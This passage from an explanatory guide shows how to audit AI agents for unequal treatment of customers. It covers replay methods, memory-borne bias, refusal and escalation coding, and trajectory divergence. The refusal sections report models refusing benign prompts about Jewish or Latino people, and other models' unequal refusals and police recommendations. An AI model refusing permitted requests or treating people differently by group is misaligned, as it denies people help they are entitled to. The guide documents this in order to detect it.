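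Drawing one step again also re-rolls every random step after it. To see why this matters, take the original complaint agent, which ignores names when it decides on refunds. It looked up the account of a customer in group B, asked her for documents and refused the refund. Suppose it makes a fresh random choice at each step. If the auditor draws one of the three steps again and lets the agent finish, it will refund her at these rates:

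| Step drawn again | Refund rate |
|---|---|
| Account lookup | 74% |
| Document request | 74% |
| Refund decision | 50% |

The account lookup had no influence on the outcome. It appears to matter as much as the document request because going back to it lets the agent redo the two decisions that follow.

Shah's remedy is to pick the latest step at which a new draw still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain, since this is the last point at which the agent could have rescued the case. For this customer it is the refund decision, which reasonably explains why she was refused. But it would point an auditor to the wrong step, because this agent treats both names alike at the refund step and differently at the request step. To locate a disparity, the auditor has to repeat the replay under both names and look for the step where the results diverge.

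Shah checked the method on artificial examples with known causes. In one, a run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The Shapley values, which measure each step's responsibility for the failure, were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and almost zero for a third, irrelevant step. They added up to 0.909, against a true value of 0.91. These checks show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but they did not test a real agent or compare groups of people.

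#### Shortcuts

Changing one action in the record alters the history behind every later decision. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about games between models, where an experimenter who keeps the original later moves instead of regenerating them can miss the main consequence.

Another shortcut is to have a model predict what would have happened. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replaced a step in a failed run with a corrected version and then determined whether the run would have succeeded. They could execute the corrected run for a set of programming problems, but they relied on a model's prediction for mathematics, web search and medical browsing. An auditor of disparate treatment shouldn't rely on such predictions, because the predicting model may respond to names differently from the agent being audited.

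The rule for assigning responsibility also blames steps too readily when an agent acts at random. It counts a step as responsible if at least one of three replacements turns failure into success. If a re-run has a 50% chance of success, at least one of three re-runs will succeed 87.5% of the time, even with nothing corrected.

### Editing the agent's own words

An agent's earlier messages may affect its later decisions apart from any facts they contain. If the complaint agent has written "we need to verify your claim" to a customer, it may then treat her claim as doubtful. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how far models respond to what they have already written. The study concerns task performance rather than the treatment of people, but its method would carry over to an audit.

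The researchers gave five models tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving mathematics problems, and revealed the instructions piece by piece over several messages. In the finished conversations, they then kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 2.7 points out of 100.

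That small average combines large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required the model to call software functions and fell by 13 points on coding tasks. Scores fell by 15 points for DeepSeek V3.2 but rose for the other four models. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures.

Replacing long replies with one word also makes the history much shorter, which could help on its own. To test this, Li and colleagues took a subset of 264 conversations and repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The gain was 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the single word, so length doesn't seem to explain the effect. The match was only approximate because it was based on words rather than the smaller units that models process.

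They also had the model answer again with nothing edited. This check matters most for conversations chosen because they went badly, since a second attempt will often go better by luck. On 40 such conversations with Qwen3-14B, both kinds of replacement still beat an unedited re-run by about 36 points.

Another test replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, but with about six attempts per conversation, some would improve by chance. The 40 Qwen conversations again give a better estimate. Replacing a single reply gained 8.5 points on average over an unedited re-run. Of the 219 replacements, 57 helped, 35 did harm and 127 made no difference.

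An audit of the complaint agent needs the same control. Suppose an auditor takes 100 customers whom the original agent asked for documents and then refused a refund, changes their names and runs the refund decision again. The agent will refund about 50 of them. It would also refund about 50 if the auditor changed nothing, because its refund rate after a request is 50% for everyone. All four rates in the crossed design therefore have to come from new runs, including the two in which the name is unchanged.

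To test whether the agent's tone contributes to the history effect, the auditor could keep each document request but replace its wording with one neutral sentence. If the history effect then fell from 8 points to 6, the wording would account for 2 points. This test would not measure how tone affects customers, because their recorded replies stay the same. Li and colleagues' results have the same limit.

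### Stored memory

An agent with a memory may start work on a new complaint with notes on the customer or lessons from other cases. Either can carry earlier unequal treatment into the new case.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested whether notes about a user change a model's judgment when they shouldn't. They gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, with questions such as how a man would feel about an unexpected promotion. They had removed any question whose answer might reasonably depend on who was asking. Each model took the test with no stored profile, with profiles of wealthy and well-connected users, and with profiles of users who faced hardship:

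| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

For Claude and Llama, adding any profile did far more damage than changing the kind of profile. As with names, it is therefore more useful to compare two profiles than to compare a profile with none. A separate test with profiles that varied only in gender, age, religion and ethnicity also found gaps, but they differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave worse advice to women and non-binary users than to men, while a version of Qwen3 did the opposite.

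Memory can also change as an agent works. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, tested six models with three memory systems over 100 exchanges each. In some runs, up to 30% of the user's messages contained a prejudiced aside, such as blaming a setback at work on people from a particular group. Every 20 exchanges, the researchers had the agent score people who differed only in group membership, for example on their likely salary, and measured how much the average scores differed between groups.

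Over 80 exchanges, the spread grew by 5.7 points on a 100-point scale with DeepSeek-V3.1 and one of the memory systems, and by 0.7 points with Claude Haiku 3 and the same memory system. In 70% of the combinations tested, prejudice about one attribute came with wider gaps on others, although random variation alone would produce an increase in about half. When a second copy of DeepSeek checked the memories and labelled the ones that seemed biased, growth in the spread fell from 5.7 points to 2.6. Using a much smaller model as the checker slightly increased the growth.

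The researchers introduced the prejudice themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary use makes agents biased. The procedure is still a good model for an audit because the agent could read its memory but not add to it during each round of scoring. Without this precaution, the complaint agent might remember the first version of a test complaint when it received the second.

Some memory systems could reinforce a bias even if no user is prejudiced. *MEMOIR* (2026) describes one that gives more weight to memories that recur in successful cases, and acknowledges that this may make a biased memory more likely to come up again. If the bank counts a cheaply closed complaint as a success, a note that customers from a certain district give up when asked for documents could gain weight every month. *MEMOIR* recommends auditing the memories with the most weight.

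A stored memory has no effect until the software adds it to the model's input. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) treats this as two decisions, whether to include a memory and how to word it. A memory that a user has owned bitcoin since 2013 is helpful if they ask how to buy some, but it doesn't establish what they should invest in now. An auditor should therefore save the text the agent received along with the contents of its memory.

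### Profiles that the agent made up

Notes about a customer may also be guesses. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a person and asked for personalised text, such as a dating profile or a description of the person's home. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person had no support in the facts. On average, 31% of claims were inventions and 11% were stereotypes. The stereotypes are more worrying for an audit, because the same three facts could lead to different guesses under different names.

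In a small pilot with two invented users, the same models updated a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125. The model kept a note about one user's "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Instructions to keep earlier notes explain some of the growth, but the five models whose profiles grew fastest removed at most 5% of their notes from one round to the next.

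Models also infer things about users that don't appear in their output. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) had simulated users ask three models about foods, hobbies and other topics that people associate with particular groups. They then used a simple classifier to predict the user's apparent group from the model's internal activations. When users mentioned stereotypically Asian interests but no race, the classifier applied to Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. When asked directly for the user's race or gender, the three models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. An auditor may therefore learn very little by asking the complaint agent what it has inferred about a customer.

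Hidden profiles can still affect what an agent does. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) recovered private facts about users from agents' choices alone.

The crossed design can include memory. The auditor runs the same series of past conversations under an A name and a B name, saves the profile the agent builds each time, and then tests a new complaint with every combination of name and profile. If the agent has noted "probably short of money" only for the B name, any harm from that note counts as part of the history effect, because the agent created the note.

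### Histories that do not fit the new name

Swapping the name in a recorded history means deciding what else to swap. The general rule is to change whatever identifies the customer and to leave whatever the agent did:

| In the recorded history | When the name changes |
|---|---|
| The name in greetings, emails and uploaded documents | Change it |
| A stored note that the customer is a Hispanic woman | Change it |
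| The agent's request for documents | Leave it |
| A note in which the agent guessed the customer's income | Leave it |
| The charges and dates on a bank statement | Leave them |
| Payments on the statement that suggest religion or ethnicity | Replace them with neutral ones in every version |

Some signs of identity will remain after this. Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested conversations in which users stated one identity and then talked about interests associated with another. When users said they were white, the classifier for Gemma 2 assigned them to the group associated with their interests more often than to the one they had stated. With Llama 3.1, it predicted the wrong gender in up to 39% of conversations.

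If the agent ignores a swapped identity, the direct effect looks too small and the history effect too large. Suppose the changed complaint agent still uses the original identity in half of the swapped files. Putting group B names on group A's histories would then produce a refund rate of 79.5% instead of 77%. The auditor would attribute 2.5 points to the name and 10.5 to the history, when the true figures are 5 and 8.

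Discarding histories that are hard to edit can also distort the result, because these are often the ones where the agent asked for documents. Suppose the auditor can't edit half of the uploaded documents and drops those histories from both groups. Out of 100 histories recorded under A names, 80 without a request and 10 with one would remain. Out of 100 under B names, 60 without a request and 20 with one would remain. With an A name on all of them, the refund rates would be 77/90, or 86%, and 64/80, or 80%. The history effect would appear to be under 6 points instead of 8. Repairing the documents in both groups is better than dropping the histories, and if the auditor has to drop some, they should report how many of those included a request.

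Other swaps are easy to make but produce cases that would never occur. If the agent asks only group B customers for a passport, putting a group A name on a file with a passport request creates a file the agent would never produce. The auditor can still measure the refund rate for that file, but the rate isn't evidence about any real customer in group A. Fresh and Shin note that when each message in a conversation depends on the last, some "what if" questions have no well-defined answer.

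The auditor can check the result from the swapped files against complaints that took the same course under both names without editing. If the changed agent decides at random on each run whether to ask, it will ask under neither name for 48 complaints in 100 and under both names for 8. In those 56 cases the histories already match, provided the customers' replies do too, so comparing the refund decisions gives the direct effect, which should be about 5 points here. If the swapped files give a very different figure, the agent may have detected something wrong with them, or those 56 complaints may not be typical of the rest.

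## Recording refusals, escalations, requests for information and tool use

An auditor who runs the same complaint under two names gets two long logs of messages and tool calls. To compare them, the auditor has to reduce each log to a short list of actions, and the rules for doing this can hide a difference between groups or create one.

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful example from medicine. Its clinical agent works through an invented case in a fixed order: it judges how urgent the case is, orders tests, receives the results, reassesses the patient, prescribes and writes up the case. The agent returns its decisions in labelled fields, from which software reads six yes-or-no outcomes. For example, "any opioid" is a yes if the painkiller's tier is 2 or higher, on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (a strong opioid).

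Labelled fields save the auditor from interpreting text, but applying a threshold to them loses information. If an agent gave weak opioids to one group and strong opioids to another, a measure of "any opioid" would show no difference. The auditor should store the tier itself and apply the threshold afterwards. Bellibatlu and colleagues drop comparisons that involve a blank field, but an audit of disparate treatment should count blanks as an outcome. They could be more common under one group's names, as unreadable ratings were for one model in the teacher audit.

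The record should also come from the agent's tool calls, because telling a customer "I have passed this to a supervisor" does not help them if the agent never contacted one. Asking the agent what it would do cannot replace this record. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) requests decisions from five models as scores, yes-or-no answers and rankings, and repeats some of them as tool calls. It concludes that an audit's design can affect the result about as much as demographic bias does.

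### Whose identity a refusal depends on

Suppose a customer named Emily asks the complaint agent to remove Jamal from their joint account. If the agent refuses, either name could be the reason, so the auditor has to vary the two names separately. Some refusal studies instead vary the identity of a person whose opinion the model has to predict.

| Whose identity varies | Example | What a higher refusal rate can mean |
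|---|---|---|
| The person making the request | Emily or Greg asks for a refund | The agent gives that person less help |
| The group the request is about | A user asks for stereotypes about Mexican or French people | The model protects that group better, or also avoids harmless discussion of it |
| The person whose view the model predicts | A user asks how a Black person would classify a text | The model avoids speaking for that group |

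*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024), an early study of whether refusals depend on who is asking, tested GPT-3.5. Each conversation opened with a short biography of the user, followed by a request that the model refused only some of the time. Asian American users got more refusals than users of other ethnicities, and women got more than men when they asked for prohibited information. Politics had a larger effect, with the model refusing 76% of right-wing requests from liberal users and 44% of those from conservatives.

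GPT-3.5 is long out of date. It also wrote the biographies itself, with only five per group, so other details in them may explain some of the differences between groups. The study is still useful because it shows that the method of counting refusals can change the result. The researchers counted refusals once by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and again by having GPT-4o judge whether each response met the request. With teenage users, GPT-3.5 tended to change the subject gently instead of using a stock phrase, so a phrase count would have made teenagers look like the age group it refused least. By GPT-4o's labels, it refused the oldest group least for prohibited information.

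Stock phrases also change over time. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%. An auditor who detected refusals only by searching for apologies would wrongly conclude that models had almost stopped refusing.

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) measured how refusal rates vary with the group a harmful request targets. It used 800 request templates, such as one for an essay arguing that a group shouldn't hold important jobs, and filled each with 41 different groups in turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B refused most often when the target was Mexican, transgender or Jewish people, and least often when it was American, Canadian, French or Taoist people, or men or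 women. GPT-4o's refusal rates, however, did not differ significantly by gender. When a request combined a highly refused group with a rarely refused one, the refusal rate was usually close to that of the highly refused group.

In these tests a refusal protects the people the request is about, so a lower refusal rate means worse treatment. But a model that refuses harmful requests about a group can also refuse harmless ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on harmful and benign prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish.

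Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing benign prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful ones (r = −0.03). A refusal rate alone doesn't show how well an agent distinguishes benign requests from harmful ones, so the auditor also has to record whether each request should have been refused.

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open-weight models to predict how people from 15 groups would classify a text. The tasks were legitimate, so they counted every refusal as a mistake. On average the models refused 1.4% of prompts about whether one sentence follows from another, 5.6% of those about politeness and 14.7% of those about offensiveness. Refusal rates varied far more between models than between tasks. On offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of prompts and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. The researchers rank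 the persona, meaning the person whose view the model predicted, third in influence after the model and the task, and conclude that earlier research had overestimated its influence.

This ranking matters less for an audit, which usually tests one model on one job. A persona can greatly change how often a single model refuses. Qwen1.5 32B, for example, refused none of the offensiveness prompts without a persona and 17.3% of those with one.

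Refusal rates also varied with the group named in the prompt. On the two sensitive tasks, the models refused an average of 14.7% of prompts about a Black person's view, 12.3% about a White person's, at most 8.3% about an Asian person's and 4.2% about an able-bodied person's. The prompts named each identity outright, and refusals may be rarer when a prompt only implies the identity, as with the dialect cues that Haq and Saldías tested.

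### Adjusting for the mix of requests

Two groups can have different refusal rates because they make different kinds of request. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the same mix:

adjusted refusal rate for group g = Σ P(refusal | g, t) × P(t),

where t is the type of request (benign or harmful in their study) and P(t) is that type's share of the whole dataset.

For the bank, the types might be ordinary complaints and complaints that mention legal action. Say the agent turns away 2% of ordinary complaints and 30% of those that mention legal action, whatever the customer's group, and the bank receives equally many complaints from each group:

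| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints that mention legal action | 10% | 25% |
| Turned away in all | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Turned away after adjustment | 6.9% | 6.9% |

Legal action comes up in 17.5% of all complaints, so both adjusted rates are 0.825 × 2% + 0.175 × 30% = 6.9%. The whole gap came from differences in how often each group's complaints mentioned legal action. The correction was smaller in Al Hasan and Biswas's data, where it changed groups' refusal rates by up to 1.2 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.2 for Teuken 7B.

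An auditor doesn't need to adjust for complaint type in a matched set, because every complaint appears under every name. The adjustment is more useful when comparing different customers, but it can also hide unequal treatment. If the agent itself assigns the types, and is more likely to mark a complaint as a legal threat when it carries a group B name, adjusting for type would remove the disparity the auditor is looking for.

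### Full and partial refusals

Researchers use similar terms for different kinds of responses. Khorramrouz and Levy call a response a partial refusal if it does what the user asked but adds a disclaimer or an ethical objection. Li, Wang and colleagues use "partial compliance" for a response that delivers only part of what the user asked for. A customer would care whether an agent gave a full refund with a lecture or half a refund without one. The auditor should therefore record how much the agent delivered separately from any comments it added.

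*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a single abstention label can hide attempted answers. In an experiment that steered five models towards not answering, the study's judge recorded abstentions and attempted answers separately. Four of the models abstained in 94% to 99% of cases and usually gave no answer at all. Qwen 3.5 abstained in 88% of cases but gave no answer in only 28%. In another 60%, it abstained and also attempted an answer, and nearly all of those responses challenged a premise of the question.

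Partial refusals are also hard to label automatically. Khorramrouz and Levy compared models' labels with those of two human annotators, using the F1 score, which combines the share of a label's uses that are correct with the share of true cases it catches. The average score was 98.4% for full refusals but only 55.9% for partial refusals and 53.5% for compliance, because the models often mistook compliance for partial refusal. Similarly, when Al Hasan and Biswas used two judge models, the judges' estimates of how often each tested model refused benign prompts had a correlation of 0.99, but their estimates of harmful compliance had a correlation of only 0.36. An auditor can reasonably count full refusals automatically, but people should check the borderline cases.

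The reason an agent gives for refusing also belongs in the record. Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, which declined 77% of them. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. If the complaint agent told group A customers that bank policy ruled out a refund, and told group B customers that their claims looked dishonest, it would be treating the two groups differently even if it refused both at the same rate.

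A separate safety filter blocked another 2% of requests, which the researchers left out of their analysis. The bank should include such cases, because customers also get no help when a filter blocks their messages.

Refusals may still be too rare to reveal much about disparate treatment. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) points out that current models seldom refuse ordinary requests for career or financial advice, so differences are more likely to appear in the quality of the help. For the complaint agent, requests for documents are therefore an obvious thing to compare.

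### Does a request for information count as a refusal?

Researchers can disagree about which responses count as abstention, a broader term for not answering. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, defines it as refusing to answer a query and excludes responses that merely reframe the question. The judge in *AbstentionBench* (2025) also counts responses that point out a problem with the question, and treats abstention as the right response when a question has no direct answer.

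There is a good case for counting a document request as a refusal, because the customer asked for money and was given more to do instead. Some customers will give up, and an agent could turn people away just by asking for papers they are unlikely to have. An audit that counted only explicit refusals would record none for that agent.

A request for information, unlike a refusal, keeps the case open, and it may be the right response. A bank that refunds every disputed charge without evidence will pay some false claims, and a doctor who asks more questions may be giving better care. Counting requests as refusals would also put an agent that asks for evidence and then pays in the same category as one that never pays.

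The auditor can take account of both arguments by following each request to its end. The original complaint agent's requests might turn out like this, per 100 customers:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for documents | 20 | 40 |
| Sent them and got a refund | 10 | 20 |
| Sent them and got no refund | 5 | 10 |
| Sent nothing and got no refund | 5 | 10 |

At this step, the agent refuses 20 customers in group A and 40 in group B if every request counts as a refusal, 5 and 10 if only unanswered requests count, and nobody if no requests count. It makes more sense to record requests as a separate kind of action, as Morla and colleagues do, and report how they ended. The auditor should also note whether the requested document was already on file or could have affected the decision, because a pointless request is closer to a refusal than a necessary one is.

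### Escalation can help or harm

To escalate a case is to pass it to someone with more authority or more resources. Whether this is good for the person concerned depends on who receives the case:

| Escalation | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A clinical agent sends a patient to intensive care | More care for a patient who needs it |
| The complaint agent passes a case to a supervisor who can approve refunds | Another chance of a refund, with some delay |
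| The complaint agent passes a case to the fraud team | Suspicion, and perhaps a frozen account |
| A home security system recommends calling the police | Danger for the person on camera, possible protection for the resident |

Suppose the complaint agent escalates 10 of every 100 customers in each group. In group A, 8 cases go to a supervisor and 2 to the fraud team, while in group B the numbers are reversed. The overall escalation rates are equal, but the agent sends group B customers to the fraud team four times as often.

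Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, studied the last kind of escalation in the table. They showed frames from 928 Amazon Ring home camera videos, recorded in three US metropolitan areas, to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked each model, in separate prompts, whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police, and repeated each question three times. Human annotators had labelled what the person in each video was doing, and 39.4% of the videos showed a theft or a break-in.

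The models' answers about crime poorly predicted their recommendations. Gemini never said that a crime was happening, but it recommended calling the police 46% of the time. Such a call could only harm a person who had rung a doorbell and waited. For videos that showed no crime, GPT-4 recommended calling the police in 11.9% of its responses, Gemini in 38.5% and Claude in 43.0%.

The researchers found fewer recommendations to call the police in whiter neighbourhoods, after controlling for the activity, the time of day, the person's skin tone and sex, and other features of the neighbourhood. They estimated that GPT-4's rate would be 31 percentage points higher in a neighbourhood with no white residents than in one with only white residents. The estimated difference was 16 points for Gemini and 9 points for Claude, though Claude's was not statistically significant. Darker skin did not raise the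 rate for any of the AI models.

Among videos that did show a crime, the unadjusted difference for Gemini was reversed. It recommended calling the police for 64.7% of videos from majority-white neighbourhoods and 51.8% of those from other neighbourhoods. A call to the police may help a resident whose package is being stolen, and on this measure residents of majority-white neighbourhoods got more of that help. A single escalation rate would combine protection for victims with suspicion of visitors, so the auditor has to record whom an escalation affects and whether the facts justified it.

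The study did not use matched sets, and videos from different neighbourhoods differ in many ways. The recorded factors explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in the models' recommendations. The results are a reason to test for disparate treatment, but they do not establish it.

How refusals are counted also affects the measured rates. GPT-4 refused 2,246 of the 2,784 requests about calling the police. Jain and colleagues left these out because the refusals were not about the videos and a company could probably get around them. GPT-4 recommended calling the police in 109 of the remaining 538 responses, or 20%, which better describes its judgment when it answers. Those 109 recommendations are 4% of all requests, which better describes what would happen if a company used the model as it was. GPT-4 also refused less often for videos from whiter neighbourhoods, so leaving out refusals removed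 a smaller share of the responses for those neighbourhoods.

### Which tools the agent uses

An agent can also treat people differently in the steps it takes before a decision. *DUCX* (Xu, Jin and Li, 2026) looked for this in MedRAX, an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The agent's language model chooses among tools, including ones that classify the image, draft a report, outline structures (segmentation) or locate a finding described in words (grounding).

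The researchers tested five language models as the driver on two sets of questions. The first set had 2,500 questions from 675 cases that experts had selected. For the second, a language model wrote 2,000 questions from 400 hospital studies, which the team had balanced by sex and age. The researchers compared men with women, and patients under 60 with older patients.

Overall accuracy was fairly similar between groups. With Qwen3 8B as the driver, the agent answered 69.1% of the expert-case questions correctly, and its accuracy for younger and older patients differed by 2.6 percentage points. Other measures showed larger gaps. The largest gap in equalized odds was 20.8 points, between age groups with Qwen3-VL 8B, though the 95% interval was 8.9 to 33.7. A combined score for accuracy and fairness fell to 28.7% with Ministral 3 8B, but this is weak evidence about fairness because the agent's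 accuracy in that test was only 29.4%.

Xu and colleagues then looked for differences inside the process, using three measures.

#### Tool-exposure gaps

The tool-exposure gap is the difference in accuracy between two groups among cases in which the agent used a given tool at least once:

gap for tool A = accuracy(group 1 | A used) − accuracy(group 2 | A used)

The gap reached 50 points for cases that used segmentation. Segmentation had the largest gaps on the expert cases, while the classifier and the grounding tool had gaps near zero. The tool for displaying images had the largest gaps on the hospital studies.

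A large gap can appear even if the tool works equally well for both groups, because the agent chooses when to use it and might use it on harder cases in one group than in the other. Small numbers can also produce extreme results. If an agent used segmentation for only two patients in each group, one wrong answer would create a 50-point gap. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting how often the agent uses a tool in each group's cases alongside the gap. It is just as important to report the number of cases.

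#### Transition matrices

A transition matrix gives the probability that the agent goes from one tool to another. For group g, the entry for tools i and j is

p(i, j) = P(next tool is j | current tool is i, group g).

Subtracting one group's matrix from the other's shows where their routes differ. The complaint agent's matrices would look like this:

| From | To | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
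| Account lookup | Document request | 20% | 40% | −20 points |
| Account lookup | Refund decision | 80% | 60% | +20 points |
| Document request | Refund decision | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The chest X-ray agent's behavior differed more by sex than by age. On the hospital studies, when the patient was a man, the agent was more likely to return to the classifier after displaying the image. It also made repeated grounding calls more often for men and for older patients, which Xu and colleagues suggest may mean that questions about these patients took more effort.

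The matrix accounts only for the current tool, so it can't show that an agent asks for a second document only when the first came from a group B customer. It also has no entry for stopping, so it wouldn't show an agent giving up earlier on one group. The bank's auditor could record stopping by adding "case closed" as a final state.

#### Reasoning gaps

Xu and colleagues also compared the text of the agent's final answers. They measured a quality score from a judge model, the number of hedging words such as "may" or "possibly", and the number of demographic words such as "elderly". The reasoning gap for each feature is the highest group average minus the lowest.

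Most gaps in hedging were small, but on the expert cases, Qwen3-VL's answers about men and women differed by an average of 5.3 hedging words, compared with 0.01 for Gemini 3 Flash. The interval for Qwen3-VL was very wide, from 0.04 to 14.4 words, so a few very long answers may account for much of the gap. Models with large hedging gaps did not necessarily have large gaps in demographic words.

A gap calculated this way also can't be negative, so chance alone will usually make it positive. A signed difference, always group A minus group B, would avoid this.

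#### Different patients or different treatment?

*DUCX* compares different patients, and this limits what its process measures can show about disparate treatment. Older patients may have more findings for the agent to locate, which would be a good clinical reason for extra grounding calls. Even if a dataset has equal numbers of patients in each age and sex group, the groups can have different illnesses. Changing the sex stated in the text would not create a clean matched set either, because the X-ray itself can reveal a patient's sex.

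Bellibatlu and colleagues avoid the problem by controlling the route. Their agent goes through its stages in a fixed sequence, and any test it orders returns the same result regardless of the patient's stated identity. This makes it easier to attribute a difference to the identity, but the agent can't show a preference for one sequence of stages over another. The complaint agent chooses its own steps, so the auditor should let the route vary and use matched complaints to make the comparison fair.

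### How differences add up over a trajectory

A single number for how much two groups' trajectories differ is sometimes useful, for example to compare two versions of an agent. One standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It suits trajectories because it can be written as a sum with one term per step.

The probability of a trajectory τ is the product of the agent's choices and the responses it gets. With group A names it is

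P_A(τ) = π_A(a₁ | h₁) × q(o₁ | h₁, a₁) × π_A(a₂ | h₂) × q(o₂ | h₂, a₂) × …

Here π_A is the agent's policy when it sees an A name, h is the history apart from the name, and q is the probability of a particular tool result or customer reply. If tools and simulated customers respond in the same way under both names, the q terms cancel when the auditor divides P_A by P_B. Taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum:

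ln [P_A(τ) / P_B(τ)] = Σₜ ln [π_A(aₜ | hₜ) / π_B(aₜ | hₜ)]

The divergence is the average of this sum over the trajectories that A names produce. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

At the complaint agent's first step, it asks for documents with probability 0.2 under A names and 0.4 under B names, so the contribution is

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) = −0.139 + 0.230 = 0.09 nats.

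At the second step, the agent refunds at the same rate under both names when the history is the same. Every ratio is therefore 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the step adds nothing to the total for the whole trajectory, which is 0.09 nats.

The later version of the agent refunds group B customers 5 percentage points less often at every history, so the second step adds to the total. It contributes 0.011 nats for histories without a request and 0.005 nats for those with one. Weighted by how often group A reaches each history, the contribution is 0.8 × 0.011 + 0.2 × 0.005, or about 0.01 nats, which raises the total to about 0.10 nats.

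These figures indicate how easily someone who sees only the agent's actions could work out which group's names it is receiving. At 0.0915 nats per case, they would need about 33 cases on average to reach evidence of 20 to 1 (ln 20 / 0.0915 ≈ 33). Someone who saw only the final refund decisions would get 0.018 nats per case and need about 166 cases, because most of the evidence is in the document requests.

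The divergence doesn't show which group is worse off. If the agent instead asked 40% of group A and 20% of group B, the divergence would be 0.10 nats, nearly the same, although the burden would fall on group A. The divergence also doesn't measure consequences. In the original example, the second step contributes zero even though group B gets 8 fewer refunds per hundred.

It can also become infinite. If the agent sometimes asks group B for a passport but never asks group A, the calculation over B's trajectories divides by zero. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' probabilities, avoids this problem:

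| Trajectory | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked, refunded | 72% | 54% | 18 points |
| Not asked, no refund | 8% | 6% | 2 points |
| Asked, refunded | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Asked, no refund | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

Half of 40 is 20 points, the same as the gap in requests. This distance is easier to explain than a figure in nats, but it doesn't generally split into a sum over steps.

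Both measures depend on how the auditor codes the log. If every difference in wording counts as a different action, almost every trajectory is unique and the distance mostly reflects phrasing. Both measures also need matched cases. With real customers, the q terms differ between groups and don't cancel, so the distance mixes the customers' behaviour with the agent's.

### A recording sheet

The auditor should write down the coding rules before seeing any results and test them on a few logs. Human labellers and judge models should label free text from copies without the customer's name, because the name could affect the label. Two labellers should code some of the same cases independently so that the auditor can see where the rules are unclear.

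The sheet below has one row for each thing to record at every step, plus a row for the outcome at the end of the case. The examples come from a group B customer's complaint.

| Record | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Number the complaint, the version and the run, and note whose identity varies | Complaint 17, group B name, run 3; the customer's identity varies |
| History | Save everything the agent had before it acted | Message and account record |
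| Action | Take it from the tool call or labelled field | Document request |
| Refusal | Record how much the agent delivered, any disclaimer, the reason given and whether a filter was responsible | None |
| Information request | Record the item, whether the bank already had it and how the request ended | Bank statement; not on file; customer sent it after six days |
| Escalation | Record who received the case, why, whom it affects and whether the facts justified it | None |
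| Tool use | List every call in order, with inputs, results, repeats and failures | One account lookup, successful |
| Blank or unreadable output | Count it as an outcome | None |
| Outcome | Record the amount paid, the time taken and how the case closed | $40 refund on day nine |

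## Telling group differences from random variation

An agent can handle the same complaint from the same customer differently on two runs. When Morla and colleagues sent Claude Haiku identical requests more than once, it returned a different score about two-thirds of the time. An auditor therefore has to know how much an agent's decisions vary across identical requests before attributing a difference to a customer's name.

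### Flip rates and score differences

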